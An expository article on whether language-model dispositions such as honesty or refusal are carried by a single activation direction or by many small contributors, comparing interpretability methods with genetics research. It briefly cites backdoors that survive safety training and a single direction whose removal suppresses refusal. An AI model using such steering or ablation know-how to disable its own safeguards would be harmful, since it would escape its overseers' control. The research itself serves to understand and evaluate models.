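# Are Language Model Dispositions Carried by One Direction or by Many Small Contributors?

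## What it means for a direction to carry a disposition

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The computation runs through many layers, and at each layer the model's state is a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers, search them for patterns and change them while the model runs. They often report that a single pattern, one direction in the space of all such lists, controls a broad tendency of the model, such as refusing harmful requests, lying or seeking power. These tendencies may instead come from many small contributors, each with only a weak effect on its own.

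A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, so a single act is weak evidence of one. A model that gives a false date may have made a mistake. Honesty would mean that the model avoids asserting what it computes to be false, on many topics, even when a lie would please the user or earn a better rating. Similarly, asking for administrator rights to install a program is weak evidence of power-seeking, which would mean gathering access, money or influence beyond what the model's tasks need, across tasks that have little else in common. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) takes such a definition from psychology, where a risk attitude is a "stable, cross-domain behavioral disposition". Some philosophers hold a view, set out in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), that whether an artificial agent has beliefs and desires also depends on how it is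 disposed to act as a whole.

A model's behaviour during a test can differ from its underlying disposition. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites models in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, survived later safety training. It proposes disturbing a model, removing the disturbance, and measuring how the model recovers in contexts that do not repeat the original cue. Most experiments on directions are less demanding and measure behaviour on only one or two sets of prompts, so any conclusion about the disposition is an extrapolation.

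### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand, that a model computes at a given layer and word position. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction is a fixed vector v in that space. The projection of an activation x onto v is a single number that measures how far x extends along v. When v has length one, the projection is the dot product x·v, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. All combinations of a few directions form a subspace, and the number of independent directions in it is its rank.

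Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from other word positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these parts communicate. Each one reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output back to it. After L layers the activation is therefore

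x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

where e is the embedding (the vector that the model looks up for the word itself), each a is the output of a layer's attention heads and each m the output of its feed-forward network. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so

x·v = e·v + a₁·v + m₁·v + … + a_L·v + m_L·v.

The value along one direction thus always has many contributors, at least formally. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 2l + 1 of them for a direction taken at the input of layer l, with layers numbered from zero. That makes 29 at layer 14, counting each attention output as one contributor instead of splitting it into heads. Whether a few of them supply most of the total has to be measured, since the formula gives only the number of contributors.

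If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, every later layer receives a changed input. Those layers compute nonlinear functions, so the final effect need not be proportional to the size of the added vector. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises this objection and concludes that methods that rely on adding vectors must be justified by their results, because the architecture doesn't guarantee that they will work. This complicates the distributed account, since contributions that add up at one layer may reinforce or cancel one another by the time they affect behaviour.

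### How researchers find and use a direction

The usual recipe is the difference in means. One collects activations on examples that show a trait and on examples that lack it, averages each group and subtracts:

v = mean(x with the trait) − mean(x without the trait).

For honesty, the two groups might be true and false answers to the same questions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used harmful and harmless requests, and the resulting direction controlled refusal in 13 chat models. This method captures every average difference between the groups, so if the true answers are also shorter, v will partly represent brevity. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this risk as contamination by factors that co-occur in the data.

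Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs, with α setting the strength:

x′ = x + αv.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With v scaled to length one,

x′ = x − (x·v)v.

In two dimensions, let x = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The projection of x onto v is 3. Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablating v gives (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer but ablated it at every layer and word position, so that no later component could add it back.

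A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. Researchers often score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with the property above a random case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A high score shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. They recommend also training the same probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from its flexibility.

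A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns, without being given a trait to look for, to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called latents, and a researcher must work out afterwards what each one responds to. Latents are obvious candidates for the "many small contributors" of the distributed account, though the survey lists their instability between training runs among their known faults.

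### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods rely on an idea older than the transformer. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that in a small language model's vectors for single words, King − Man + Woman landed very close to Queen. The difference between male and female words was roughly the same vector each time. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and others, generalised this to the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

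The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features and is false, because some models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak form covers only some features. Lee and colleagues object that no counterexample can refute it, because any feature that fails can be excluded from the "some". They ask researchers to specify the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data in every claim. A model trained on the board game Othello shows why the description of the feature matters. Linear probes on its activations told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the stones on the same boards were labeled "mine" and "yours". The description of honesty is likely to matter at least as much, because people agree on it far less than on the description of a game piece.

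Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, in which a direction may be a step added to an activation, a readout applied to it, or one term in a sum. A steering vector is a step and a probe is a readout, and they respond differently to a change of units. If we multiply the first entry of every activation by ten, we must also multiply the steering vector's first entry by ten to preserve its effect, but divide the probe's first weight by ten to preserve its score. So a steering vector and a probe can contain the same numbers and still be different kinds of object, and using one as the other requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.

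### Reading, moving and explaining variation

"This direction carries honesty" can therefore mean at least three things. It can mean that the projection onto the direction separates honest cases from dishonest ones. It can mean that steering along the direction or ablating it changes how honestly the model acts. Or it can mean that the direction accounts for why honesty varies between prompts, contexts or models. One way to make this third meaning precise is to imagine holding the projection at its average in every case, with everything else unchanged, and measuring how much of the spread in behaviour disappears.

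An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. A chat model serves the customers of a shop, and its inclination to lie on a given prompt is a score

L = 3p + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₀.

Here p is the projection onto a direction v, and each c is the contribution of something else in the prompt, such as a deadline, a sales target or a flattering customer. Across ordinary prompts, p varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.2, while each c has a standard deviation of 0.5. All 51 quantities vary independently.

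Steering with α = 4 raises L by 12, which is more than three times its natural standard deviation of about 3.6 and could make a very honest model very dishonest. But 3p accounts for little of the natural variation in L. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and 3p contributes 0.36 of L's total variance of 12.86, or about 3%. If p were held at its average, the model would still lie on nearly the same prompts. Using p to predict those prompts would work little better than chance.

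The same layer could also contain a direction w whose projection closely follows L, as a by-product that no later step uses. A probe along w would identify the lies almost perfectly, but adding any amount of w would change nothing. A second model could have the same v and the same formula, but with each c 0.1 higher on average. Its score would be 5 points higher on average, and v would not contribute to that difference, even though steering with v works equally well in both models.

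In real models, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous range of directions in three models, from the difference in means, which joins the averages of the two classes, to a version corrected for how widely the examples of each class spread. They compared the directions at equal side effects on unrelated text, so that none had an advantage from disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for reading and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and directions nearer the difference in means were better for steering. Their geometric analysis suggests that this may be because a good probe gives less weight to directions in which examples differ for irrelevant reasons, which helps it classify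 but moves it away from the difference in means.

The direction that best separates two kinds of cases can be poor at steering the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The direction that separated the cases best scored only 0.156 on the measure of steering success, and it also caused refusals and repetition. An average of four separate probes scored 0.530.

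Steering with a direction can shift a disposition on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions in one chat model and found it more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed the same way. Adding a direction and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about whether it carries a disposition. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), adding a direction was enough to make a model's responses derail, but ablating it still left 9 derailed responses in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other. Even an ablation with no effect would not prove that the model doesn't use the direction, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

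Evidence on variation, unlike steering evidence, comes from differences that nobody induced by changing activations. *EigenBench* (2025) gave each of five models five personas, such as utilitarian or corporate, and scored the 25 combinations on how well their conduct fitted a set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. This split does not explain what inside the models produces the differences, but it shows that a direction that distinguishes one model from another could fail to account for most of the variation in such a population. Steering experiments alone cannot measure the split, however strong their effects.

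### Strong and weak forms of the two accounts

On the strong single-direction account, the projection of a model's activations onto one direction tracks the disposition in both new and familiar situations. Shifting that projection shifts the disposition, and holding it constant removes nearly all of the disposition's natural variation. The weak account requires only that shifting activations along some direction reliably shifts the disposition in the settings tested. Other directions may have the same effect, and the account doesn't specify how much of the natural variation any of them explains.

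In the strong version of the distributed account, a disposition is the sum of many contributors, none of them dominant, and no single direction gives much control over it. In the weak version, many contributors produce the variation, but their outputs may combine along one direction before they affect behaviour. Steering along that direction would then work well.

The strong forms of the two accounts exclude each other, but the weak forms can both be true of the same model, because the residual stream's projection onto a single direction is a sum of contributions from many components. A successful steering experiment therefore supports the weak single-direction account and counts against the strong distributed one, but it doesn't show whether the disposition has one cause or hundreds.

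### What genetics brings to the question

Genetics has faced a similar problem with human traits. A variant is a place in the genome where people differ. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences account for. A genome-wide association study tests very many variants at once for association with a trait, without choosing genes in advance. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants.

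Heritability is easy to misread because it concerns differences in a trait. Genes build human hands, but most differences in the number of fingers come from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Similarly, the direction v in the shop model has a large effect on lying but explains almost none of the variation in it.

The comparison between model dispositions and genetic traits is an analogy that no established body of work has tested. It is worth testing because a linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation, just as a polygenic score is a weighted sum of genetic variants. Geneticists began with single genes that theory suggested and ended with thousands of small effects. They had to learn how to count weak contributors and how well a predictor works outside the population it was fitted to. If dispositions are distributed in the same way, probes should lose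 accuracy on new kinds of prompts for similar reasons. That loss alone would not prove that dispositions are distributed, since a badly estimated single direction would also lose accuracy on new kinds of prompts.

The analogy with genetics is weaker when it comes to units. Genetic variants exist whether or not anyone studies them, but the residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The number of contributors therefore depends on whether one counts attention heads, layers or autoencoder latents, and the same disposition might look concentrated when counted in one unit and spread out when counted in another. However, model researchers can change any activation and rerun the same prompt, an experiment that has no counterpart in human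 genetics.

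## How genetics moved from single genes to thousands of small effects

Some human traits depend on a single gene. People with two faulty copies of the gene CFTR develop cystic fibrosis, and one copy of the gene HTT with a long enough run of repeated DNA causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. These traits are inherited in the ratios Gregor Mendel found in pea plants in the 1860s. Height does not follow those ratios, and the adult heights of children with one tall and one short parent vary over a continuous range. Around 1900, many biologists took this to mean that Mendel's rules covered only special cases.

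In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that Mendel's rules also produce continuous variation, provided that many genes each contribute a little. In modern notation, a person's value for a trait is

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + e

where each x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that the person carries of one version of a variant, each a is the effect of one copy, and e stands for everything that isn't genetic. If people inherit the variants independently, the variances add, as they did in the shop model, and each variant contributes

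2p(1 − p)a²

to the total, where p is the frequency of the version counted. Suppose that 100 variants have equal effects and that p is one half for all of them. Each then supplies 1% of the genetic variance. About 95% of people carry between 86 and 114 of the 200 possible copies, and their genetic values follow a bell curve. The infinitesimal model is the limit of this process, with infinitely many variants whose effects are infinitely small.

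Fisher's approach let breeders and statisticians calculate how closely relatives should resemble one another without identifying any gene. They could not use it to find out how many genes affected a trait, or which ones. When researchers learned to read individual variants, the work was at first so expensive that a study could cover only a few, and they had to guess which ones to test.

### The serotonin transporter gene

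In a candidate gene study, researchers choose a gene based on a theory of the trait, find a common variant in or near it, and test a few hundred people for that variant. They then compare how often each version occurs in people with the trait and in people without it. If a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they report an association. Like the difference in means, this comparison can pick up unrelated differences between the groups. If the groups differ in ancestry, any variant whose frequency differs between the ancestries may look like a cause.

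For depression, the serotonin transporter gene was an obvious candidate. Its protein takes the chemical messenger serotonin back into nerve cells, and a widely used class of antidepressants blocks that protein. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that regulates the gene, comes in a short and a long version, and the gene is less active with the short one. The difference in length also made the two versions easy to tell apart with 1990s methods.

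Early comparisons of depressed people with others gave inconsistent results. Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, proposed that the short version of the gene raises the risk of depression only in people under stress. In support, they cited experiments in which mice with a disrupted copy of the gene were more fearful than other mice under stress, but no different without it. They tested the idea in 847 people whom researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, had followed from age 3 to 26. They counted each person's stressful events after age 21, such as trouble with work, money, housing or relationships.

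Stress raised depressive symptoms more in people with a short copy than in people with two long ones (p = 0.02), but the variant had no significant effect on its own. Among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with a short copy became depressed, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. But only 29 people with two long copies had that many events, so the 17% represents about five people.

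The paper became one of the most cited in psychiatric genetics, but attempts to repeat its result gave conflicting results, as did studies of the variant's direct effect. *The Genetics of Major Depression* (2014) lists five meta-analyses (pooled analyses of earlier studies) of that direct effect, three of which reached significance. It also reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for depression by then, with few robust findings. Culverhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, pooled data on 38,802 people under a plan fixed in advance. They found that stress was a strong risk factor and that the variant had no effect on risk. They concluded that any interaction between the two must be modest and appear only in limited situations.

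Defenders of the candidate gene approach replied that large studies might measure depression and stress too crudely, and that researchers might have picked the right genes but the wrong variants within them. They also said that genome-wide studies had left out repeat variants such as 5-HTTLPR.

### A test of eighteen candidate genes

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, designed a test that covered all three replies. They searched the literature from 1991 to 2016 and found 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. For 16 of these, one variant had received most of the attention, and 5-HTTLPR alone featured in 38% of the studies. They registered their analyses before running them. The samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, depending on the measure.

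Border and colleagues used eight measures of depression, including lifetime diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and five measures of adversity, such as childhood trauma. Their threshold for significance was lenient because they divided 0.05 by the 16 variants, which gives about 0.003, but did not correct further for the number of outcomes. Only one direct effect met this threshold. Each copy of one version of a variant in the gene COMT lowered scores for current severity by 1.7%, and a study would need more than 100,000 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. None of the 512 tests for an interaction with adversity was significant, although chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average.

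They also tested each gene as a whole, in case earlier studies had picked the right gene but the wrong variant. Only DRD2, which encodes a dopamine receptor, showed an association, and only in one of the two datasets. As a set, the 18 genes, which researchers had selected through twenty-five years of biological reasoning, were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

Crude measurement can't explain this result. Border and colleagues simulated data in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. Their test still detected effects just large enough for a study of 1,000 people to have a 50% chance of finding them. The real measurements were also good enough to show a strong effect of childhood trauma, which multiplied the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 1.66. The figure for the interaction between trauma and 5-HTTLPR was 0.99, where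 1 means no interaction.

Border and colleagues also tried to replicate the 16 strongest associations from a genome-wide study of depression. Only three passed the same threshold in a separate British sample of about 115,000 people, in line with the two to seven they expected for such small effects. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a small effect, even in a large sample. Their results do rule out the large effects that candidate gene studies had reported.

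### Why most of the findings were false

Suppose that researchers test 10,000 hypotheses, each that some variant affects a trait, and that 1 in 100 is true. Suppose also that their studies have a power of 10%, meaning that they detect a true effect one time in ten. The 100 true hypotheses then yield 10 significant results. At a 5% threshold, the 9,900 false ones yield 495. So 495 of the 505 significant findings, or 98%, are false. In general, with a share π of true hypotheses, a threshold α and a power w, the false share is

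α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + wπ).

Replication helps little if the new studies are as small as the old ones. One of the 10 true findings would pass a second test, as would about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 96% of the findings that passed both tests would still be false. Raising the power of the first studies to 80% would still leave 86% of their findings false. A stricter significance threshold would reduce the false share far more, but small studies would then detect almost no real effects.

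The argument goes back to a 2005 paper by John Ioannidis, and *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* extends it to the choices made within a single study of genes and environments. A researcher who can define the gene, the stress and the outcome in several ways runs several tests. At a 5% significance threshold, ten independent tests of a false hypothesis have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. A search through 10,000 autoencoder latents for one that tracks honesty has the same problem, since about 500 would appear to track it by chance at that threshold.

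The 10% power in this example is probably too high. The strongest variant in the genome-wide study that Border and colleagues used multiplies the odds of depression by 1.044, and a study needs about 34,100 people to detect it 80% of the time. They cite a review of 103 gene-by-environment studies in which the median sample was 345. A study of that size would have about 6% power to detect even this variant, compared with a 5% chance of a significant result for a variant with no effect. Small studies could keep reporting large effects because an estimate would have to be at least about seven times the size of the true effect to reach significance. Roughly one in five significant results would also have the wrong sign.

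The specific figure of 1 in 100 hypotheses being true is harder to defend. If thousands of variants influence depression, many candidate genes may have some effect on it, and a claim that one of them matters might be true but trivial. But the claims in the literature were about effects large enough to detect in a few hundred people, and these are much rarer. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that the more widely the risk is spread, the less likely any single common variant is to have a strong and reproducible interaction.

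Most of the failures then went unpublished. In the review of 103 studies, 96% of novel findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts, and the failed replications had larger samples than the successful ones. If every test in the example above were published, only about 5% of the results would be significant.

### Genome-wide studies and the missing heritability

Because a genome-wide association study tests a million or more variants, geneticists accept only those with p below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million. In the example above, the 9,900 false hypotheses would yield 0.0005 findings at this threshold. A threshold this strict requires an enormous sample, which geneticists obtained by pooling data across dozens and later hundreds of studies.

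The associations found by genome-wide studies were reliable and very small. The first three such studies of height had a combined total of more than 50,000 participants and found 54 places in the genome that together explained about 5% of the variation, as *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* recounts. By 2010 a study of over 180,000 people had found 180 places, which explained about 10%. Twin studies had estimated the heritability of height at about 80%. Geneticists called the difference the missing heritability and proposed rare variants, gene interactions and errors in the twin studies as explanations.

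Much of it turned out to lie in common variants too weak to pass the threshold. Yang and colleagues showed this in 2010 by estimating the total contribution of all the measured variants without identifying individual ones. They compared pairs of people who were not close relatives and estimated the total from how strongly similarity in height was related to the small differences in how many variants each pair shared. The variants accounted for about 45% of the variance in height, according to a summary by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2019).

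If that estimate was right, larger samples would eventually reveal the variants themselves. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) pooled 281 studies with 5.4 million participants and identified 12,111 independent variants. These accounted for 40% of the variance in height in people of European ancestry, but much less in other populations. If they contributed equally, each would explain about 0.003% of the variance. By Fisher's formula, each copy of a variant with a frequency of one half would then change height by about half a millimetre.

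Yengo and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, smaller datasets in the same way, showing how the number of known contributors grew with sample size.

| People in the analysis | Independent variants found | Share of the genome near them |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21.6% |

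The genetics of height stayed the same from the first row to the last. The number of contributors a study finds depends on its statistical power, so a short list of significant causes is poor evidence that a trait has few causes.

The variants cluster in 7,209 segments that cover about a fifth of the genome. Variants in these segments account for essentially all of the heritability that common variants contribute in people of European ancestry, while segments around a random set of comparable variants accounted for only about 27%. Even in a sample of 5.4 million people, then, the many variants that influence height were concentrated in a limited part of the genome. Some geneticists had expected that large enough samples would implicate effectively every gene, an idea close to what is now known as the omnigenic model.

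### What whole-genome sequencing added

The mapped common variants explained about half of the heritability of height estimated from twin studies. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the rest in complete genome sequences from 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They estimated how much 40 million variants, including some with frequencies as low as 0.01%, together contribute to 34 traits and diseases.

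On average, the variants accounted for about 88% of the heritability that the same researchers estimated from relatives in the database. Common variants supplied 68 percentage points, and variants with a frequency below 1% supplied 20. For height, sequencing accounted for 71% of the variance, compared with 88% estimated from relatives. The two estimates did not differ significantly for fifteen traits, but for the length of telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes, sequencing recovered only about a third of the heritability estimated from relatives. Most of the contributing variants have still not been identified. The common variants that individually passed the threshold explained, on average, 31% of the heritability due to common variants, and the rare variants that passed explained 11% of the heritability due to rare variants.

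The 88% also depends on the estimate from relatives being right. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev compares the sequencing result with two studies that used random genetic differences within families, which differences in upbringing affect much less. All three give an average heritability of about 30%, whereas twin studies of similar traits give 50–60%. Gusev concludes that twin studies counted shared environments as genetic effects and that much of the missing heritability never existed. These averages combine different traits in different populations, and some individual traits don't match them. For body mass index, one of the within-family methods gives 39–55%, well above the 29–34% from the other method and from sequencing. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* notes that both sides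 consider the sequencing study decisive but disagree about what it shows.

Behavioural traits were the hardest to measure without confounding. Gusev reports that the sequencing estimates of heritability for education and for a test of reasoning were 48–61% before any correction for ancestry or geography. They fell to 32–34% after Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for where in Britain people were born, while the estimate for height hardly changed. People with different ancestry live in different places, and places differ in schools and incomes, so many genetic variants can predict education without affecting it. A predictor that adds up thousands of small effects can include a little of this confounding in each one, which is hard to detect by examining the effects individually.

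### Single genes within a distributed trait

Even a trait with thousands of contributors can respond strongly to a change in one gene. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, comes from a change in the gene FGFR3 and makes adults more than 40 cm shorter than average. It occurs in only about one birth in 25,000, so it contributes well under 1% of the variance in height. Wainschtein and colleagues found a less extreme case in alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that doctors measure in blood tests. A small deletion in the gene ASGR1 raises the enzyme's level by 1.43 standard deviations per copy. The deletion has a frequency of 0.8%, so it contributes 2 × 0.008 × 0.992 × 1.43², or about 3% of the variance, the largest share for any variant in their study.

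The genes behind rare growth disorders also contribute to ordinary differences in height. Yengo and colleagues examined 462 genes in which mutations cause abnormal skeletal growth, and found that common height variants tend to cluster near them. The densest cluster in the genome, with 25 independent variants, is next to the gene ACAN. A damaging mutation in ACAN can make a person unusually short, while the common variants nearby change height only slightly.

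*Beyond Mendel*, a 2026 review, describes the same division across genetics. Experiments that disable a gene are good at revealing what can drastically change a trait, but they explain little of the ordinary variation between individuals. Steering in the shop model has a similar limit. For example, FGFR3 mutations that cause achondroplasia show that the gene can have a powerful effect on height, but they don't explain why one healthy adult is taller than another.

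## How to measure whether a trait is concentrated or spread out

Activations have no natural units comparable to genetic variants, so researchers must choose what to count. They can count the directions from which a probe can read a trait, the directions that change behaviour when added or removed, or the components that write to a direction. These counts can differ widely within one model. Suppose two entries of an activation hold the same yes-or-no value, but later layers use only the first entry, and twelve attention heads write to that entry. The three counts are then two, one and twelve, respectively.

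The number of components comes from splitting a projection into component outputs, as in the residual stream formula. The other two counts require experiments.

### Removing one direction

The simplest experiment is to find a direction with a probe or a difference in means, ablate it while the model runs, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers usually conclude that the model depended on the direction if the behaviour disappears, and that it did not if the behaviour survives.

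Both conclusions assume that ablation removes the information. Jiang (2026) tested this assumption in *Refit the Probe*, using small models trained on tasks with a known internal variable, such as whether a string of digits has so far contained an odd number of ones. Jiang ablated the direction a probe had found, then trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

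The example with two copies shows how this can happen. The activation is (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The behaviour fails if later layers use the first entry and is unaffected if they use the second, but a new probe can read y from the second entry in either case. On a task that required tracking the depth of nested brackets, ablation reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, while a new probe could still read the depth as well as before. The size of the drop therefore measures how much the model relies on the ablated copy of the information.

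### Removing directions until a probe fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed repeating the ablation until no copy is left. Their procedure, iterative nullspace projection, has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the trait from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction as well.
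4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the number of rounds looks like a count of the independent directions that hold the trait. Ravfogel and colleagues applied the procedure to gender in word vectors. At first, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions hold information about gender.

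But the number of rounds depends on which direction each round removes. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the gender experiments but removed the difference in means instead of a probe's direction. They needed one projection, and they report that nullspace projection needs 10 to 15. The type of probe Ravfogel and colleagues used depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes, so removing its direction can leave most other examples well separated.

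*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. One projection can therefore be enough with two classes, because projecting out the difference in means makes the averages equal. In the example, that difference is (1, 1), and projecting it out turns (y, y) into (0, 0), which removes both copies of y.

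So for any trait with two classes, removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to stop linear probes from detecting the trait in the data used to find that direction, even if a thousand components contribute to it. A count of one is therefore no evidence for the single-direction account, and neither is a count of 35 for the distributed account, since it may only mean that each round removed a poorly chosen direction.

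Extra rounds also cause damage by changing other properties of the word vectors, such as how well they match human ratings of similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same changes by removing random directions. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the language model BERT using both nullspace projection and their own method, which changes activations as little as possible. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while their method removed 17 dimensions and left none readable. Parts of speech seemed to matter most at layer 6 with nullspace projection, but at layer 11 with their method.

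Nullspace projection is more useful for thorough ablation than for counting directions. On two of Jiang's three tasks, the models lost at most 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy after ablation of one direction. They lost 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture after removal of all the directions found over many rounds, but at most 3.9% after removal of random subspaces of the same size. The models therefore depended on information that the single ablation had made look unimportant. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used the procedure to find several separate truth directions, while accepting that it is not ideal for erasure.

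A linear probe's failure also doesn't rule out nonlinear information. After the 35 rounds on word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. This can happen when two classes have equal averages but differ in how widely their examples spread, as *MANCE* (2026) describes. For example, if honest answers all had a projection of 0 and dishonest ones had −1 or +1 equally often, a linear probe would learn nothing, but distance from zero would separate them perfectly.

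### Counting autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders provide units to count, called latents. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes on these latents for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy and deference, and converted each probe into a steering vector. Of the 16,384 latents, between 48 and 113 accounted for half of a vector's squared length, and between 315 and 595 accounted for 95%. Yap calls these vectors extremely sparse because 48 latents are only 0.3% of the total, but 48 is still many more than the single latent we might expect from a strong single-direction account.

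These figures describe the probe's vector, which need not affect behaviour. The probe for risk calibration (how boldly the agent acts) predicted its trait as accurately as the probe for eagerness to use tools, and 83 latents made up half of the risk probe's vector. But steering with that vector only made the agent ask its user fewer questions, without making it do anything else instead. The count of 83 therefore measures how widely the information the probe reads is spread across latents, but not how many causes the behaviour has.

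Counting behaviours gives yet another answer. Yap's five vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so they count as five contributors by direction. But all five mainly shifted the agent between acting alone and asking the user, which is perhaps a single disposition. The overlap is exaggerated because two of the five behavioural measures came from the same count of questions to the user.

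It also matters whether a single latent is a good unit. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts at each of four places in two of Google's open-weight Gemma language models. Each method had to detect a concept in text and steer the model towards it. For steering, another language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

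| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Inaccurate descriptions caused much of the latents' poor detection, since choosing the latent with labeled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But the latents chosen this way were no better at steering. The difference in means beat single latents at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the latents' own descriptions, which should have favoured the latents.

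This is evidence against treating one latent as the carrier of a concept, but weaker evidence about dispositions. Many of the concepts were closer to topics or individual words than to traits like honesty. Wu and colleagues also steered with one latent at a time, so their results don't show how well a weighted combination of dozens would work, which is the approach that follows from the distributed account.

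### The effective number of contributors

A plain count treats a contributor that supplies 90% of a total the same as one that supplies 0.01%. The effective number of contributors corrects this by weighting each one by its size:

N = (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ²

where vᵢ is the amount that contributor i supplies, for example its share of the variance. If ten contributors supply 0.1 each, the sum is 1 and the sum of squares is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so N = 10. If one supplies 0.91 and nine supply 0.01 each, the sum of squares is 0.8281 + 0.0009 = 0.829, and N is about 1.2. There are ten contributors in both cases, but in the second the total is almost as concentrated as if there were only one.

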